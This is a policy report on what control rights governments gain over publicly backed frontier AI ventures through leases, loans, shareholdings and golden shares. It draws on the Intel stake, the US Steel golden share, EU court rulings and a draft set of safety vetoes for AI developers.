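# Government control rights in publicly backed frontier AI ventures

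## Hybrid AI ventures and the decisions a government might want to control

A hybrid AI venture is an AI developer or data centre project that private companies run but that depends on public money, land, permits or contracts. States have intervened in private industry before, mostly in emergencies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America, Incorporated* describes how the US government had car plants make tanks in the Second World War and took stakes in banks and carmakers in 2008. More recently, it bought about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and 15 percent of MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, without an emergency. Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) finds similar moves in India, Europe and the Gulf, including subsidies, procurement, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes.

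A government's say over what an AI model may do, or who may use it, depends on the government's control rights; providing money or land is not enough. A control right is a legal power to make, block or learn of a decision in someone else's enterprise. Some control rights would change what a company does with a dangerous model, while others are nominal, meaning that they exist on paper but would not change the decision at issue.

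### The layers of a venture

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training and running models also requires land, electric power, and a data centre with chips inside it. Often a cloud operator manages the machines and rents out computing time. Google designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and trains its own models, while other developers rent most of what they use.

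Different organisations can hold different layers of a venture, as at the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing federal land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank that develops data centres and power plants. OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced in August that SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre and that OpenAI will lease about 8 gigawatts of it for 20 years, partly for frontier training. The companies expect the first 800 megawatts in 2028.

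| Layer | Who holds it at the Ohio campus | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Department of Energy for the federal part, private owners for the rest | Who may build, and on what terms |
| Power | SB Energy (gas plants), the utility AEP Ohio (transmission lines) | Whether the site has electricity |
| Data centre | SB Energy | Entry, cooling, maintenance, switching off the building |
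| Chips | Nvidia, as exclusive supplier | Which hardware the site receives |
| Cloud operator | The August announcements name none | Whose computations run on the machines |
| Developer and model | OpenAI | Training, safeguards, access, release |

The layers are less separate than a table suggests. SB Energy (2026) lists Nvidia, SoftBank and OpenAI as investors in SB Energy, so OpenAI will partly own its landlord. The federal share of the land is also uncertain. According to Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, permit filings suggest that SB Energy will put a large group of data centres on a little over 1,000 acres of private land next to the federal site. It is unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings will be on federal land. A condition in the federal lease would not by itself apply to buildings on the private land.

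Other projects divide the layers differently. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a campus on federal land at Paducah, Kentucky, which the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate. NextEra Energy will build and own the power plants, and two other companies will sell the electricity under an agreement that still needs approval from Kentucky's utility regulator. The department describes the investment of more than $100 billion as privately funded and names no AI developer. The department's *Powering America's AI Future* covers a $26.5 billion federal loan package that went to two utilities, so in that case public credit supported the power layer rather than model development.

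*Who Can Say No?* (2026) concludes that frontier AI has no single centre of control, because the chain from computing power to model to application crosses borders and no organisation holds all of it. A government's rights at one layer do not automatically extend to the next. For example, a government that leases out the land for a data centre may have considerable control over how the site's wetlands are treated but none over the model.

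### The decisions that matter for safety

Five decisions carry most of the risk. The developer makes nearly all of them.

A hybrid AI venture decides whether to train a model and whether to continue once training has begun. The decision to continue can have to be made within minutes. After a two-week pause in training in August 2026, OpenAI described monitoring tools that should alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

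Developers decide separately who gets access to a model and when to release it, and they can make both decisions in stages. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic giving models to selected partners first and slowing some releases. A developer can also use a model internally long before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to externally deployed models, but only in some cases to internal ones. A government right that begins at public release would therefore not cover earlier partner access or internal use.

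A government might also want to control how the weights are protected. Anyone who steals a copy has the model, and a later order to the developer cannot undo the theft. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear technology on the grounds that weights can spread around the world within hours.

The last decision is when to shut down, which can mean halting a training run, withdrawing a model from customers or cutting power to a building. Different companies may have to carry out these actions. If hospitals or banks rely on a model, switching it off abruptly also causes harm.

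### Four kinds of control right

A government can hold a veto, a command right, an information right or a takeover right over such decisions. A veto lets it block what the company proposes. For example, the US government's golden share in US Steel is a special share that lets it forbid a specified list of corporate decisions. A command right lets the government require an action. A priority order under the US Defense Production Act, for instance, obliges a company to serve the government before its other customers. An information right gives officials access to information, as when a board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but cannot vote. A takeover right puts the government, or someone it appoints, in charge of the operation, usually for a limited time and after the operator has failed.

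A veto can keep a model off the market, but it cannot fix a faulty safeguard on a model that millions of people already use. A command can require the repair, but it works only if the company has staff able and willing to make it. Takeover appears to be the strongest right, but it requires the most from the government, which must find people who can run what it has taken over. Information rights change nothing directly, but the other three are hard to use well without them. Some legal instruments combine several of these rights. For example, an operating licence, without which an activity is illegal, commonly lets a regulator carry out inspections, amend the licence's terms, and suspend or revoke it.

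### Who decides when the contract is silent

No lease or loan agreement can list every decision that may come up over 20 years. The economic theory of ownership starts from this limit. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it.

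Their example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract has no clause about a second print run. The printer owns the press, so the printer decides whether to print more. The two will probably agree on a price, but it will be higher because the printer can refuse.

A government that leases land to a data centre is in the publisher's position. If the lease has no clause about model releases, the government has no contractual right over them, however much the land is worth. It may have leverage, since the developer might delay a release to get the next parcel, but only while the developer wants something from it. Unlike a publisher, a government can also legislate. Grossman and Hart recognise this when they exclude from an owner's rights any that the government has taken by force.

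Grossman and Hart also assume that buying a company gives the buyer no new access to information, because an outsider could have contracted for any audit that an owner could order. They concede in a footnote that the right to audit is sometimes itself a residual right. On this view, a government could obtain safety test results by contract without owning any shares, and owning many shares would not guarantee access to the results.

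Suppose a publisher buys a printer's press and keeps the printer on as manager. The publisher has the right to order a second print run at any time. But only the printer knows whether the press can handle it, so the publisher approves whatever the printer recommends. In the terms of *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the publisher has formal authority, which is the right to decide, while the printer has real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

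In their model, a superior learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal. If an agency can properly examine one AI release in five, and the developer always understands its own AI model, then E is 0.2 and e is 1. The developer's choice then stands in 80 percent of cases, even though the agency has the final say on every release.

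The agency loses less when the two sides want similar things. Aghion and Tirole write the superior's expected benefit, before the cost of learning, as EB + (1 − E)eαB, where B is the value of her preferred option and α, a number above 0 and up to 1, is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. With the figures above and the same legal right, the agency gets 92 percent of what it could have had if α is 0.9, but only 44 percent if α is 0.3.

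The model's result depends on α being positive. An official who thought an unexamined release was more likely to do harm than good would find it safer to refuse every release. Ignorance can therefore lead a government with a veto to approve everything or to refuse everything, and in either case it doesn't distinguish safe AI models from unsafe ones.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including overload, urgency, and a division of power among several superiors who must all agree. All are familiar in government. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may communicate less when the superior can overrule him. The theory describes hierarchies, and a developer with its own lawyers is not the state's employee, but this independence strengthens the last point. A government that holds a veto and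 relies on voluntary briefings may find that the developer tells it less.

### Four test cases and five questions

Whether a right gives the government real or only nominal control depends on the decision, so it helps to choose a few decisions and assess each right against them.

- STOP: can the government prevent or delay the release of a particular model, as the 2026 restrictions on model releases set out to do?
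- CHANGE: can it alter a model's safeguards or terms of use? The change could go either way, since a government may want a safeguard tightened or a limit on its own use removed.
- SEE: can it find out what an unreleased model is able to do?
- RUN: can it keep the systems running, or shut them down safely, when the operator fails or refuses?

A right may do well on one and be useless on the rest. Five questions bring out why.

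1. What triggers it? Some rights are always available. Others wait for a missed payment, a declared emergency or a proven breach, and a dangerous model may appear with none of these.
2. What does it cover? A right may attach to a parcel of land, a building, a company, a contract or a model.
3. How fast does it work? The yardsticks are the hour within which OpenAI's procedure should pause a suspicious run, and the hours in which weights can spread. A right that takes months of notices and hearings may still suit a planned release, but not a theft.
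4. How is it enforced if the company refuses? Damages after the event do not undo a release. A very heavy penalty can also be hard to use, because it falls on bystanders. In Ohio, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. A landlord threatening to close such a campus over one model would face opposition from well beyond OpenAI.
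5. Who in government holds it? A land office or a loan office may have no one who can evaluate a model. Roles can also conflict: Kalash argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firewalls between them.

### An imagined venture

A simple hypothetical venture shares features with several real ones. A frontier developer trains its model in a data centre on federal land. Another company, the builder, built the data centre with the help of a public loan, and owns and operates it. The builder rents the land from one federal agency and owes the loan to another. The developer rents computing capacity from the builder and has no contract with either agency. Only the developer holds the model's weights, and the government owns no shares in either company.

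The developer's own tests now show that its newest model can break into well-defended computer networks, and the developer plans to release it in ten days. Officials who hear of this will first read the lease and the loan agreement. The two agencies have contracts only with the builder. If neither contract has a clause about models, the developer decides whether to release the model. Closing the building might not stop the release, because the developer could run a copy of the weights in another data centre.

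If the builder goes bankrupt instead, the agencies are better placed. Depending on the terms, the lender may be able to claim the building and the landlord may be able to end the lease. Either agency would then have a running data centre, and would need the developer's engineers to tell it which machines it could safely turn off.

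## Ordinary shareholdings

If the government in the imagined venture had bought 5 percent of the developer, it would own none of the model's weights, because the company owns them and a shareholder owns only part of the company. The residual rights over the weights, including the right to decide whether to release the model, would stay with the company's board of directors and the managers it appoints.

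### What a minority shareholder can do

A share normally carries economic rights, voting rights and information rights, which a contract or the company's charter can separate. The economic rights entitle the owner to dividends and to the proceeds from selling the share. A government can hold economic rights worth billions of dollars without having any say in the business.

Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter. Delaware law, which governs Intel, OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the board responsible for managing the company. A shareholder with 5 percent can vote against a director but cannot order the board to delay a product. A shareholder resolution about a product is normally only advisory, even if most shareholders back it.

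Information rights are narrow too. A shareholder in a Delaware company can demand certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and can go to court if the company does not comply within five business days. Since a 2025 amendment, the right has mostly covered formal documents such as minutes, annual accounts and papers given to the board. A shareholder would probably see a model's safety tests only if managers had given them to the board.

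Shareholders can also sue directors for breaching their duties. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Holders of at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce that duty, so a 5 percent stake would be enough. But the court would ask whether the directors were informed, free of conflicts and within sound judgment, and a risky release could pass that test.

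### The Intel agreement

The US government's stake in Intel shows how little control a large shareholding can carry. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), which disclosed the deal to investors, describes Intel's August 22, 2025 agreement with the Department of Commerce to issue up to 433.3 million shares for $8.87 billion. About $5.7 billion of this was grant money that the government had awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises US chipmaking. The other $3.2 billion was due under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

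The average price was $20.47 a share, below the market price. Intel put the stake at 9.9 percent in its press release. Commerce was to receive 274.6 million shares when Intel received the grant money. The remaining 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released as Intel receives the Secure Enclave payments.

Intel's signed agreement with the US government, which Intel (2025) attached to its filing, provides for ordinary voting stock but restricts how the government votes. Under section 4.6, the Commerce Department must attend every shareholder meeting, vote for every nominee and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and vote against everything else. Three days before the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the government would hold non-voting shares, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

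Commerce may vote as it likes only when a proposal would breach the agreement, impair Intel's ability to comply with it, or end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the federal government, and it never has to vote in a way that breaks the law. These exceptions don't give Commerce a veto, since the other shareholders can still outvote it.

The pledge strengthens Intel's management. Holders of 3.97 billion of the company's 5.02 billion shares took part in the May 2026 annual meeting, according to Intel (2026). If Commerce had voted all 433.3 million shares from the deal in the board's favor, the board would have needed only about 44 percent of the other votes cast to reach a majority.

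The government also gets no board seat at Intel and, according to the press release, no "other governance or information rights". At most, it has the inspection rights of any shareholder. It cannot easily protest by selling its shares, as small investors usually do. Commerce could not transfer the shares in the first year, and after that it can sell them only in offerings that banks spread among many buyers.

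Only the warrants come near to a control right. They let Commerce buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Intel can still sell the foundry, but doing so would be expensive for its other shareholders, and more so as the share price rises. According to Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the company sold new shares at $95 in August 2026. At that price, exercising the warrants would gain the government about $18 billion. A government could set a similar financial penalty for breaking a developer's safety promise, if it could define a breach clearly enough.

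The government gave up contractual rights to get these shares. Commerce agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the original grant agreement as discharged as far as the law allows, except those for Secure Enclave. The deal also cancelled the government's rights to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants and to share in profits from the projects those grants had funded. The exchange has done well as an investment. At $95 a share, all 433.3 million shares would be worth about $41 billion. But the government's percentage stake has shrunk because Intel has issued more stock, which the deal doesn't prevent. The full allotment was about 8.6 percent of the company in March 2026 and, counting only the August sale, would now be about 8.2 percent.

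The government still has some influence over Intel. Intel warned investors in a filing that the government's large stake, together with its power over laws and regulations, could limit the deals the company can make. But most of that influence comes from powers the government had before it owned any shares.

### When a stake carries control

The share of a company that a state owns can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Many technology companies give their founders shares with ten votes each and sell one-vote shares to everyone else. If the founders of such a company hold 20 of its 100 shares, a state that bought the other 80 would own 80% of the company but have only about 29% of the votes.

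| What the state holds | Votes per founder share | State's votes | Founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ordinary shares | 1 | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20% |
| 50 ordinary shares | 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20% |
| 5 ordinary shares | 10 | 5 of 280 (1.8%) | 71.4% |
| 50 ordinary shares | 10 | 50 of 280 (17.9%) | 71.4% |
| Half of each class: 10 founder-type and 40 ordinary shares | 10 | 140 of 280 (50%) | 35.7% |

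In the last row the founders keep only 10 of the ten-vote shares.

With one vote per share, a state's 5 percent stake can change the outcome only of a close vote, such as one where the other shareholders split 48 to 47. Under a pledge like the one in the Intel agreement, the state must vote with the board, so it loses even that influence.

A shareholder with exactly half of the votes can block a resolution that needs a majority, but cannot pass one if everyone else votes against it, because a majority means more than half. In practice, some shareholders don't vote. If 79 percent of the other shares were voted, roughly the overall turnout at Intel's meeting, a state with 50 of the 100 shares would cast about 56 percent of the votes. Deadlock is more likely at a private company with a few attentive investors.

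If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, founders who own a fraction f of the company have 10f votes for every 1 − f held by everyone else. They have a majority once f exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. A state could therefore own 90 percent of the company in ordinary shares and lose every simple-majority vote to founders who own the other 10 percent.

These figures also apply only where ordinary shareholders elect the directors. At OpenAI, the restructuring of October 2025 gave the company's nonprofit foundation, not its ordinary shareholders, the right to appoint and remove directors. A government with 5 percent of OpenAI's ordinary shares would therefore have no say over who sits on the board unless it negotiated that right. Another solution is a golden share, a single share that carries a veto.

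### The 2026 proposals for AI developers

President Trump took up the idea of public stakes in AI companies in June 2026, when he told reporters aboard Air Force One that such stakes could make the American public a partner in the companies. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent. In the reported remarks, Trump spoke about making Americans richer and AI more popular, but not about shareholder votes or safety.

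OpenAI's own suggestion became public on July 2, when the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says that OpenAI wants other developers to give up similar stakes. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Axios adds that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, whereas the Intel stake rested on the CHIPS Act. In early November, Wu's *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026) still described the stake as a proposal by OpenAI.

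The reports do not specify what votes or information the 5 percent would carry. If OpenAI offered the Intel terms, the government would gain money but no formal power over models. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in the releases it was deciding whether to limit. That could affect how well it regulates, but it would not change what its shares let it decide.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, would give a new public fund half ownership of each AI company it covers, through a one-time tax payable in newly issued shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, chips and other computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. The fund would also receive a matching share of any stock that these companies issued later.

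The bill addresses ten-vote shares by requiring a company to hand over stock from each class in exact proportion, as in the last row of the table. The fund would then hold half of the votes and half of the economic value, and founders who had controlled 71.4 percent of the votes would be left with 35.7 percent. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra stock to raise the fund's holding to 60 percent, giving it a majority.

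A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders supply, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. One seat would go to someone with experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, and another to a representative of public safety or national security.

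The commission would have to put as many representatives on each company's board as the commission's shares allow. Sanders had promised "equal representation" in an earlier opinion article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, but under the bill's wording, half of the shares could win every seat if one vote elects all the directors and some private shareholders don't vote. If everyone votes, the result could be a deadlock. The representatives would pursue goals that include public safety and worker welfare, and the bill protects them from lawsuits when those goals conflict with profit.

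This is much closer to control than the Intel stake, but the commission would have no authority to issue an order about a model. To stop a release, its directors would have to learn of the plan and persuade enough of their colleagues to block it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* raises a separate objection, that one owner would have representatives with the same goals on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

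The bill has made little progress. In August BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, listed one sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026). The bill lapses if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

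### A passive stake in the four test cases

Suppose again that the developer in the imagined venture plans to release its dangerous model in ten days, and that the government owns 5 percent on the same terms as its stake in Intel.

On STOP, the stake gives the government no vote on the release. It could ask a court for an emergency order against the directors, but it would have to show a probable breach of duty, and a danger to the public is not by itself a breach. The US government has restricted releases by other means. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that pressure from the administration led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first. Anthropic briefly disabled two models after the Commerce Department imposed export controls. The department also holds the Intel shares, but it needed no shares in Anthropic to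 impose those controls.

Ordinary shares do not secure CHANGE either, because management sets safeguards and terms of use. The government could press for a stricter policy in meetings with executives, as large investors often do, but the executives could decline.

The stake might help a little with SEE. A demand for board papers could reveal test results that the directors had already received, though perhaps not until after the model's release if the company resisted. The stake would not let officials run their own tests.

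A shareholder has no right to enter the data centre or to take over and run the systems. If the developer goes bankrupt, its creditors are paid before its shareholders, so the government's 5 percent stake could become worthless just when the government needed someone to keep the systems running.

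## Golden shares

A golden share gives a government the veto that an ordinary minority stake lacks. The share usually has no economic value. The company's charter lists decisions that require the holder's consent, such as selling a factory or moving the headquarters.

The holder of a golden share can block certain specified decisions, even if the board and every other shareholder want them, but has no say over any others. A regulatory order needs a law that authorises it, and that law normally covers a whole industry, whereas a golden share binds one company, which has usually accepted it in return for something it wanted from the government.

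Some writers use "golden share" more loosely. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes government ownership of AI companies, applies the term to the partial stakes now under discussion, even if they come with no veto.

### From British privatisation to a general tool

Britain popularised golden shares in the 1980s, when it sold state companies but wanted to stop unwelcome buyers from taking control of some of them. The government typically kept one "special share" with a face value of £1. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) gives Britain's share in the defence company BAE Systems and France's in its competitor Thales as examples. Britain also kept a golden share in its air traffic control provider (Bauerle Danzman, 2025, *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?*).

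British ministers did not always use these powers to block takeovers. The golden share in the carmaker Jaguar was meant to limit any one investor to a 15 percent stake until the end of 1990, but the government gave up the restriction in 1989 and Ford bought the company. BP took over the oil company Britoil in 1988 after the government used its golden share to obtain assurances about Britoil's future.

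Governments elsewhere also kept considerable power over the companies they sold. In *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2009), Bortolotti and Faccio found that governments in developed countries still controlled 62.4 percent of privatised companies at the end of 2000. Governments in common-law countries such as Britain typically relied on golden shares, while those in civil-law countries tended to keep large shareholdings. The figure does not show how often governments used their control to change a company's decision.

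### The US Steel agreement

The US government obtained its golden share in US Steel by reviewing a foreign takeover. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act allows the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, to examine foreign acquisitions of American businesses for threats to national security. The committee can impose conditions, and the president can block the deal. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the purchase in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement.

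That agreement is not public, but US Steel wrote the vetoes into its charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes. The charter names Donald Trump. While he is president, the company needs written consent from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it needs consent from the agencies that monitor the agreement, which S&P Global (2025) identifies as the Treasury and Commerce departments.

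| Decision that needs consent | When the veto ends |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant | June 18, 2027 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | June 18, 2030 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | June 18, 2035 |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying promised investment | No date |
| Changing the name, moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving the legal domicile abroad | No date |
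| Making a material acquisition of a competing US business | No date |
| Charging average spot prices below 85 percent of a market index over six months | No date |
| Departing from the monitoring agencies' recommendations on trade actions | No date |
| Taking direct financial aid from the Japanese government, with exceptions | No date |
| Making material changes to US raw material and steel sourcing, with exceptions | No date |
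| Amending the charter, except as the security agreement allows | No date |

The share is perpetual, but the vetoes most important to workers expire. The plant closure vetoes also have exceptions for temporary idling and events outside the company's control.

Lawyers disagree about how new the U.S. Steel golden share is. Heifetz, in *The Nippon-U. S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans*, argues that the label is mostly symbolic, because CFIUS often demands vetoes over moving facilities abroad and the president could always direct the agencies that hold those vetoes. Heifetz finds the economic terms, such as protecting salaries, much more unusual. Joseloff (2025), in *Following de novo CFIUS review, U.S. government approves Nippon Steel’s proposed acquisition*, sees a larger change, because under an ordinary security agreement the government mainly punishes a breach after it happens,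 while a shareholder with vetoes takes part in the decision.

### What happened at Granite City

In early September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, US Steel told about 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that the plant would stop processing steel in November. Commerce Secretary Lutnick learned of the plan and called US Steel's chief executive. According to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), Lutnick said that the government would not allow the plan and that Trump would use the golden share. On September 19 the company announced that it would keep supplying the plant with steel slabs.

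The government seems to have threatened to use its veto without formally using it. The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* states that the administration exercised the veto. But a White House statement quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025) credits "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". US Steel declined to discuss this account and said only that it had found a way to keep using slabs at the plant.

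It is also unclear whether the veto covered the plan. Granite City had made no raw steel since 2023, and the company had promised not to lay anyone off or reduce pay. US Steel said it was complying with the agreement, while the steelworkers' union accused it of trying to evade it. The company might have argued that the stoppage was temporary idling, which needs no consent, but it backed down before anyone tested this in court.

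The threat worked in favourable conditions. The company had told hundreds of people about the plan two months ahead, and officials needed no special expertise to understand what a plant stoppage meant.

U. S. Steel (2025) announced in December that it was restarting one of Granite City's two blast furnaces, and U. S. Steel (2026) reported in March that the furnace was running and that the company had hired about 400 people for it. The company attributes the restart to customer demand. Political pressure may have helped, but the golden share gave the government no right to order a restart.

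The golden share also leaves some jobs unprotected. It does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants, as Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) points out. The labour scholars quoted there thought the vetoes could help the union in its 2026 contract talks, but that workers' jobs now depended more on politics.

Two months after the Granite City reversal, Trump delegated the vetoes to the under secretary of commerce for international trade and appointed a government lawyer to U.S. Steel's board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*).

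### Valid in court, harder to enforce

The legality of a golden share is a separate question from whether the government can make a company obey it. The Harvard Law Review article deals mainly with legality and concludes that the US Steel share would probably survive a challenge. Under Section 721, courts cannot review the president's finding of a security threat. They can review the terms of a security agreement, but those terms need only address the threat as the executive branch defines it.

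The main precedent is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2014. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The court held that the government had denied Ralls due process, because it should have told the company what it was doing, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. But the court did not question the finding of a security threat. According to the article, the ruling suggests that a company might win a fairer procedure and still be left with the condition, since the government could repeat the process correctly. US Steel would have an even weaker case because it agreed to the terms.

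Bauerle Danzman describes the government's enforcement options as "relatively weak" if Nippon Steel did not invest the money it had promised, especially if the company were in financial trouble. She can be right even if the promise is legally enforceable, because a court may uphold a promise to invest billions of dollars that a struggling company does not have.

The charter's main sanction is that any listed act without consent is void. This is strong against legal transactions. If US Steel sold a plant without consent, the government could argue that the sale never took effect and that the buyer owned nothing. The sanction is much weaker against physical acts, since declaring a shutdown void does not restart the plant. It is weakest against inaction. The charter forbids US Steel to "fail to follow" the agencies' recommendations on trade actions, which makes the veto close to a command. But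 if the company does nothing, a court has no transaction to cancel, and the government would have to seek a penalty or an order compelling the company to act.

The Harvard article also praises the share's flexibility. An ordinary security agreement sets fixed rules, whereas a golden share lets the company try to persuade the government that a particular closure makes sense. But officials can ask for something unrelated in return for their consent. The US Steel charter sets no test for refusing consent, requires no reasons and gives the government no deadline. European judges have struck down golden shares that gave governments that kind of discretion.

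### Why Belgium's veto survived

The European Union "does not generally allow" golden shares, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s ‘Golden Share’ breaches government’s proper role*. The European Court of Justice treats them as restrictions on the free movement of capital because they can deter investors from other member states. A government can justify a golden share only if the share protects an important public interest, goes no further than necessary and follows criteria that investors can know in advance.

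On June 4, 2002, the European Court of Justice struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and upheld Belgium's in two energy companies, Distrigaz and the pipeline operator SNTC. Both governments wanted to secure energy supplies, and the court accepted this as a legitimate aim.

France required investors to get the minister's approval before their holdings passed certain thresholds, and the minister could also oppose the sale of important assets. The rules set no precise criteria for using either power, so investors could not tell when the minister would refuse, and a court would have had little basis for reviewing a refusal.

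Belgium's veto covered only strategic assets, such as pipelines, and certain management decisions about them. The companies notified the minister but did not need prior approval. The minister could object only within strict time limits, and only if the decision threatened the country's energy policy. The minister had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

In 2003 the court also rejected Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA. The share let the government veto the sale of certain airports and came with a 15 percent limit on any investor's votes. Britain argued that this was merely a private arrangement in a company's articles, but the court disagreed because the restrictions kept investors from taking a real part in managing the company.

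These rulings do not bind the United States, but they would apply to an EU government that wanted a golden share in an AI developer. The Belgian system would also demand more of officials than the US Steel arrangement. The Belgian company could go ahead unless the government objected in time, whereas US Steel has to wait for the government's approval. Under the Belgian system, an agency would have to understand a planned AI release and explain in writing what was wrong with it before the deadline.

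### Chips in Japan and internet companies in China

Japan's government holds a golden share in Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. Rapidus has received very large public subsidies, and in early 2026 the government also invested 100 billion yen through a public agency. It took the golden share at that time, which lets it veto important management decisions. One purpose is to prevent foreign buyers from acquiring the company or its technology. The government reportedly also holds non-voting shares that it can convert into voting ones to increase its control if the business gets into trouble. The golden share is too new to have much of a record.

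China's "special management shares" concern what a technology company shows its users, so they are closer to what a government might want from an AI developer. A state-backed investor buys about 1 percent of an operating subsidiary and usually receives a board seat. In 2021 one such investor bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, an official with a background in internet regulation. State investors have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of the social network Weibo and the online retailer Alibaba.

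Press accounts describe powers over content and, in some companies, over senior appointments and business plans. The terms vary and few are public. TikTok has said that the ByteDance stake concerns only the Chinese business and gives the state no role in TikTok.

Documented cases of these shares changing a decision are hard to find. Chinese regulators can already order the companies to remove content or close a service. In 2018, they used this power to make ByteDance shut down its popular joke app Neihan Duanzi, three years before the state took its stake in the ByteDance subsidiary. ByteDance's founder apologised and promised to expand the content review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. A seat inside the company may still let officials learn of plans earlier and object more quietly.

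### Drafting a golden share for AI safety

The US government could seek a golden share in an AI developer under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, but that section applies only to certain foreign investments. Otherwise, the government would have to ask for the share in return for a loan, lease or contract, or Congress would have to require it.

The government would also have to hold its share in the right company. The US government's vetoes bind US Steel but not its Japanese parent, and China's 1 percent stake is in a subsidiary. If a developer's charter bound only the company that runs its chatbot, a sister company could train the next model without the government's consent. The charter would have to cover every affiliate that trains models or holds weights, and require consent before any of them transferred weights to a company outside that group.

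Four vetoes would cover the decisions most relevant to safety. In the table, a "covered model" is one that exceeds an agreed level of capability, for example in attacking computer networks.

| The developer would need consent to... | This could stop... | It would not stop... |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a covered model's weights or give anyone outside the company a copy | A planned public release of the weights | Theft of the weights |
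| Give customers, partners or its own staff access to a covered model, beyond a named testing team | A launch, a partner preview or general internal use | Internal use that managers conceal |
| Send a covered model's weights abroad | A planned move to a foreign data centre | Foreign customers using a model that runs at home |
| Dissolve the safety team, or cut its staff or computing budget by more than 20 percent in a year | A formal closure or an open budget cut | Resignations, or managers ignoring the team's advice |

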